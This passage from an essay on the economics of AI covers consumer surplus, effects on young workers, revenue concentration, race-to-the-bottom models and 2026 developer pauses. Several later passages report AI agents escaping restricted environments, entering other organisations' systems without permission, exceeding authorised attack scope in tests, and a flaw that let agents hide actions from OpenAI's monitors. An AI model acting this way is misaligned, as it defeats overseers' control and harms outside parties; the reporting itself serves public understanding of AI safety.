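The median user would have given up chatbots for only about $11 a month, so a minority who value them highly account for most of the total. If everybody had valued them at the median, the total would have been about $16 billion. But 12 percent of users refused even $500, and the total leaves out any value they place on chatbots above that amount. The survey also relies on what people say they would do, and someone who has never gone a month without a chatbot may misjudge how much she would miss it.

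Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion American consumer surplus with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion and conclude that users get most of the value, much as in Nordhaus's estimate. That revenue figure is a forecast for 2025 and excludes what businesses pay for AI. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and a source had told Reuters that Anthropic's yearly rate passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year. If they are roughly right, the two companies' combined worldwide revenue is not far below the American consumer surplus. But comparing those two totals would understate users' share, because it counts what businesses pay and not what they gain, so the true split is unknown.

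Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at four leading companies. Some of the users' gain may have come from investors, who were paying for free services in the hope of later profits. That gain could shrink if investors lost patience or if a few surviving companies raised their prices.

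### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence on workers is less encouraging. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll processor, to follow firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Software development and customer service rank high.

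Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, that shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

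Firms have reduced employment mostly by not hiring beginners, rather than by dismissing workers. The China shock instead hurt established factory workers most. As with the telephone operators, no mass layoff draws attention to the people who lose out.

The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI substituted for some workers and complemented others, but the study does not establish that AI caused the difference. The more exposed jobs also differ from the less exposed ones in other ways, and the table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes after adjusting for some of these differences.

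| Difference between occupations taken into account | Shortfall for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 (could be zero) |

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap when the study first appeared in 2025. The table gives that explanation little support, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so a weak market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. But if AI weakened that market, controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

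Remote work is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They argue that firms with remote staff prefer experienced people because beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with. High exposure to either one, considered separately, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained and most of the apparent effect of AI disappeared. Firms that had offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

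The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also linked graduate unemployment to remote work, not AI. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, although they are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

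Yet when the Stanford researchers used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, their gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. One study counts how many young people have jobs, while the other measures what share of new hires are junior. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. AI cannot have started a decline that began before ChatGPT, but it is a plausible reason for the widening since mid-2025, when models were improving quickly. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by Good Morning America, calls this research "collectively inconclusive", which is fair for now.

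### More code, but not much more software

AI may also raise activity by more than it raises useful output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. If a team writes code three times as fast but one person still has to check it all, the team can release code only as fast as that person can check it. Restrepo would call this a bottleneck, and it protects the people who check code only until AI can do that too.

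Only 3.7 percent of American firms reported using AI in a September 2023 Census Bureau survey, according to Employ America, a research group. By 2026, about 22 percent did, although the bureau had since broadened the question to cover any business function. The low use in 2023 is another reason to doubt that AI caused the early fall in junior hiring. Low use also means that most firms have yet to adjust to AI.

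Labour's share of output in American nonfarm business was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947. But most of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT, so something else must have caused most of it. The figures also come from an economy in which AI still works alongside people in most tasks, and workers may gain when AI does only part of their job. Early results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do the whole job.

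### Who earns the revenue

Leading AI developers employ few people relative to their revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that in May 2026, Anthropic had annual revenue of about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the largest public companies. If Anthropic paid its employees an average of $1 million each, their pay would take only 7 percent of its revenue. Developers also spend enormous sums on computing, so the rest is not all profit. Chips and data centres take workers to build too, so labour's share is higher across the whole industry than at Anthropic.

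Nvidia has profited much more reliably from AI than the developers who buy its chips. In its financial year to January 2025, it made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion, a margin of 56%. In the quarter to July 2026 alone, its revenue was $96.2 billion. Model developers have several close rivals, and a new model can be copied or matched within a year. Nvidia has few close rivals, and a new one would need years of design work and access to some of the world's most advanced factories.

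Few companies can afford to supply computing power for AI. A typical one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Google controls the most AI computing power, largely because it designs its own chips. This helps competition by giving Nvidia a rival, but Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. Low prices for models could therefore depend on a few suppliers that could later charge more or favour their own products.

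The benefits have also reached some countries much faster than others. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14 percent in poorer ones. Cheaper models and free open ones should help close that gap, but in 2025 about 2.2 billion people still had no internet connection.

Poorer countries also sell the kind of work that AI does. The Philippines' outsourcing industry employs about 1.8 million people, many of them in call centres. AI may give a Filipino student a free tutor but also let an American bank close the call centre where she hoped to work. American payroll records would omit that lost job, even though a survey of consumer surplus would count her gain from the tutor.

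## How AI developers have traded speed against safety

Prices and payroll records also leave out the risk of accidents. When a steam boiler exploded, it wrecked one factory, and other owners could buy better boilers. If rivalry led AI developers to risk a worldwide disaster, the harm would no longer be limited and correctable in this way.

### Why teams in a race cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

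The number of teams is n. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team's capability ranges from 0 to μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and μ and e are both 1. If both are perfectly safe, each has an even chance of winning and can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety level to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.505. The other team has the same temptation. They keep cutting until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where a better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger. Each can then expect only 0.25.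 In general, teams in this position choose

s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
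| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", an AI race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, more hostility between them, or more knowledge of their capabilities. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of hostility, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the least capable teams take the most risk.

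Adding teams or information sometimes lowers the risk. With μ at 5, e at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because a weak team rarely wins against four others. When μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability run a 67 percent risk, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own.

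*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of them could compete with the leading companies.

People in a laboratory behaved somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's previous choice, which the model leaves out because its teams choose only once. This is mildly encouraging, since people who copy an opponent's unsafe choices may also copy safe ones.

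### When customers or insurers demand safety

The teams in Armstrong's model have no customers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that hurts only themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that customers will find out about the carelessness and refuse to buy.

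Suppose two developers split a market worth $12 million in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost $1 million, and skipping them doubles a developer's speed. If customers find out that one developer skipped precautions, the other gets the whole market.

| Expected profit | No chance of discovery | 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a careful rival | $5 million | $5 million |
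| Careless, with a careful rival | $8 million | $4 million |
| Careful, with a careless rival | $3 million | $7 million |
| Careless, with a careless rival | $6 million | $4.5 million |

If customers cannot find out that a developer has been careless, each developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, but if there is a 50 percent chance that they will find out, each earns more by being careful. Whether competition rewards care can therefore depend on what customers can see. But if the first developer to finish also won a prize worth $100 million, losing some customers would hardly matter.

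OpenAI, at least, thinks customers care about safety. *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as the company's "most aligned" and describes a test of whether models facing a very hard task go beyond the target they have permission to attack. The previous model did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But the test was OpenAI's own. Within a month, the company had withheld Astra's successor, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, a flaw customers would have had trouble discovering for themselves.

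Insurers can do some of the checking. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before it insured them, so factory owners had a financial reason to buy safe ones. This works only for losses that an insurer can pay. When the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and in 1957 Congress capped the companies' liability.

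Making losing less painful can also reduce the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong's model with a promise by developers to donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the losers value those causes too, they mind losing less. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk in the table's five-team race from 60 to 20 percent when nobody knows any team's capability. But the teams would have to believe that the winner would pay.

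### Planes, cars and nuclear weapons

Flying has become much safer under competition. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over those decades, many governments let airlines compete more freely on fares and routes. Competition still had dangers. Nancy Rose found in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones.

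Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, investigators published the causes, and Boeing lost more than $20 billion. Rivalry contributed to the mistake, but everyone could see it, and engineers could fix it before more people died.

Cars also became safer, though competition contributed less at first. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Carmakers had long offered seat belts, but many buyers did not want them, and the government required them in new cars from 1968. Competition helped more once buyers could compare how safe cars were. In 2012, an institute funded by insurers introduced a crash test in which the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first eleven luxury models tested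 performed acceptably, and carmakers soon redesigned their cars.

Car buyers care less about people outside the car than about those inside it. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by about 80 percent between 2009 and 2022, and one suspected reason is the popularity of larger vehicles, which tend to protect their occupants.

The nuclear arms race had hardly any of these protections. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons expert later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding, but the public did not see his report until 2013. The people at risk were not customers, so they could not switch to a safer supplier.

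| | Can outsiders see accidents? | Who is at risk? | Can victims make the maker pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes, quickly | Mostly customers | Usually |
| Cars | Yes, in statistics and crash tests | Customers and bystanders | Often |
| Nuclear weapons | Often not for decades | Everyone | Hardly ever |
| Faulty AI products | Sometimes | Mostly customers | Sometimes |
| Loss of control over AI | Perhaps too late | Everyone | Not if the damage is large enough |

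Markets deal fairly well with problems like an AI model that writes bad code, but a developer that loses control of an AI system endangers people who never chose its product, much as a nuclear-armed state does.

The nuclear record is partly encouraging, since no nuclear bomb has exploded by accident and the superpowers eventually agreed on arms limits. It also casts doubt on the idea that rivals are safer if they know less about each other. Around 1960, many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, which helped to justify a larger American build-up. Satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, and later let each government check that the other was keeping to the limits agreed in 1972.

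### If only one developer slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

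| Three developers in Gan's model | Share of computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows as far as a common rule would require | 35% for each of the other two | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The race lasts 18 months without the common rule and 69 months with it. A single cautious developer achieves only about a quarter as much as the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. If all three developers raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls only to 54 percent, because they respond by racing harder.

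These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that developers would race at the assumed speed. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The comparison between one developer and a common rule is more useful than either percentage, but it also depends on the size of the prize for winning.

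In Gan's model, developers also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every discovery immediately, because then nobody can get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result, because the teams in their model learn how far along their rivals are but not how to catch up. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. That finding fits the Cold War better than Armstrong's result does.

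### Pledges, pauses and releases in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong's model predicts similar behavior from a leader whose rivals are close behind.

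Later in the year, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work.

| When | What the developer did | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused one stage of training for models it planned to release | It resumed after two weeks |
| August | Anthropic paused some higher-risk training | It resumed after several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
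| September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | It planned to start in January |

Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents got out of restricted environments or into other organisations' systems without permission.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

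On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He had hoped to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe, but warned that commercial incentives could also cause a race to the bottom. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

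ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointing out that Meta had chosen to delay a model. His position is reasonable if each company's mistakes mostly hurt itself and its customers, but if they endanger everyone, what the least careful company does matters. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) notes that President Trump also dismissed calls for regulation.

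David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with rules and small ones often cannot. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article, reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the public is watching the debate about AI. Sacks could still be right about the cost to small companies, even if nobody intends it. The article adds that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown, which could reduce orders for his chips if it led to fewer new models.

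Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down could be accused of collusion, just like rivals who agree to raise prices. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Gan suggests that regulators could treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

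### Did the rivals restrain themselves?

The pauses set OpenAI back. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security delayed OpenAI's research, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also gave up a release while it was competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

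Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained its next model. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security.

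But outsiders can check very little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market listing documents, which described safety measures as a risk to investors. The blogger accepts that some delay probably happened, because false statements in such documents carry legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing new models in the meantime, and smaller-scale research continued.

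OpenAI's agents had already escaped when the company withheld the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and within two months it was selling Astra, a riskier kind of model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. The company had tightened its monitoring and filters by then.

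Airlines also became safer by acting after accidents, so it is not damning in itself that AI developers do the same. Learning this way is reasonable if each accident is small and people notice it. The AI incidents so far have been small enough to correct, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

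It is less certain that people would notice the next one. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own tests found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. A more capable model may be able to use a difficult route.

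Both readings are partly right. Developers who cared only about winning would probably not have withheld a finished model or delayed a major training run when no accident had occurred. But the real developers slowed by days or weeks, while the common rule in Gan's model adds more than four years.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its main parts as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The agreement has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

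CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to have independent board committees review whether they are complying. Audits could make accidents more visible, which helped in aviation, but the companies do not have to publish the results. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards for them, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may well prefer a lenient one.

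On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, he suggested mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise only after showing that their safeguards work. Many employees at both companies reportedly believed that their most powerful unreleased models were no longer safe to release.

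Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have shown more interest in regulating AI, but Trump could veto their bills.
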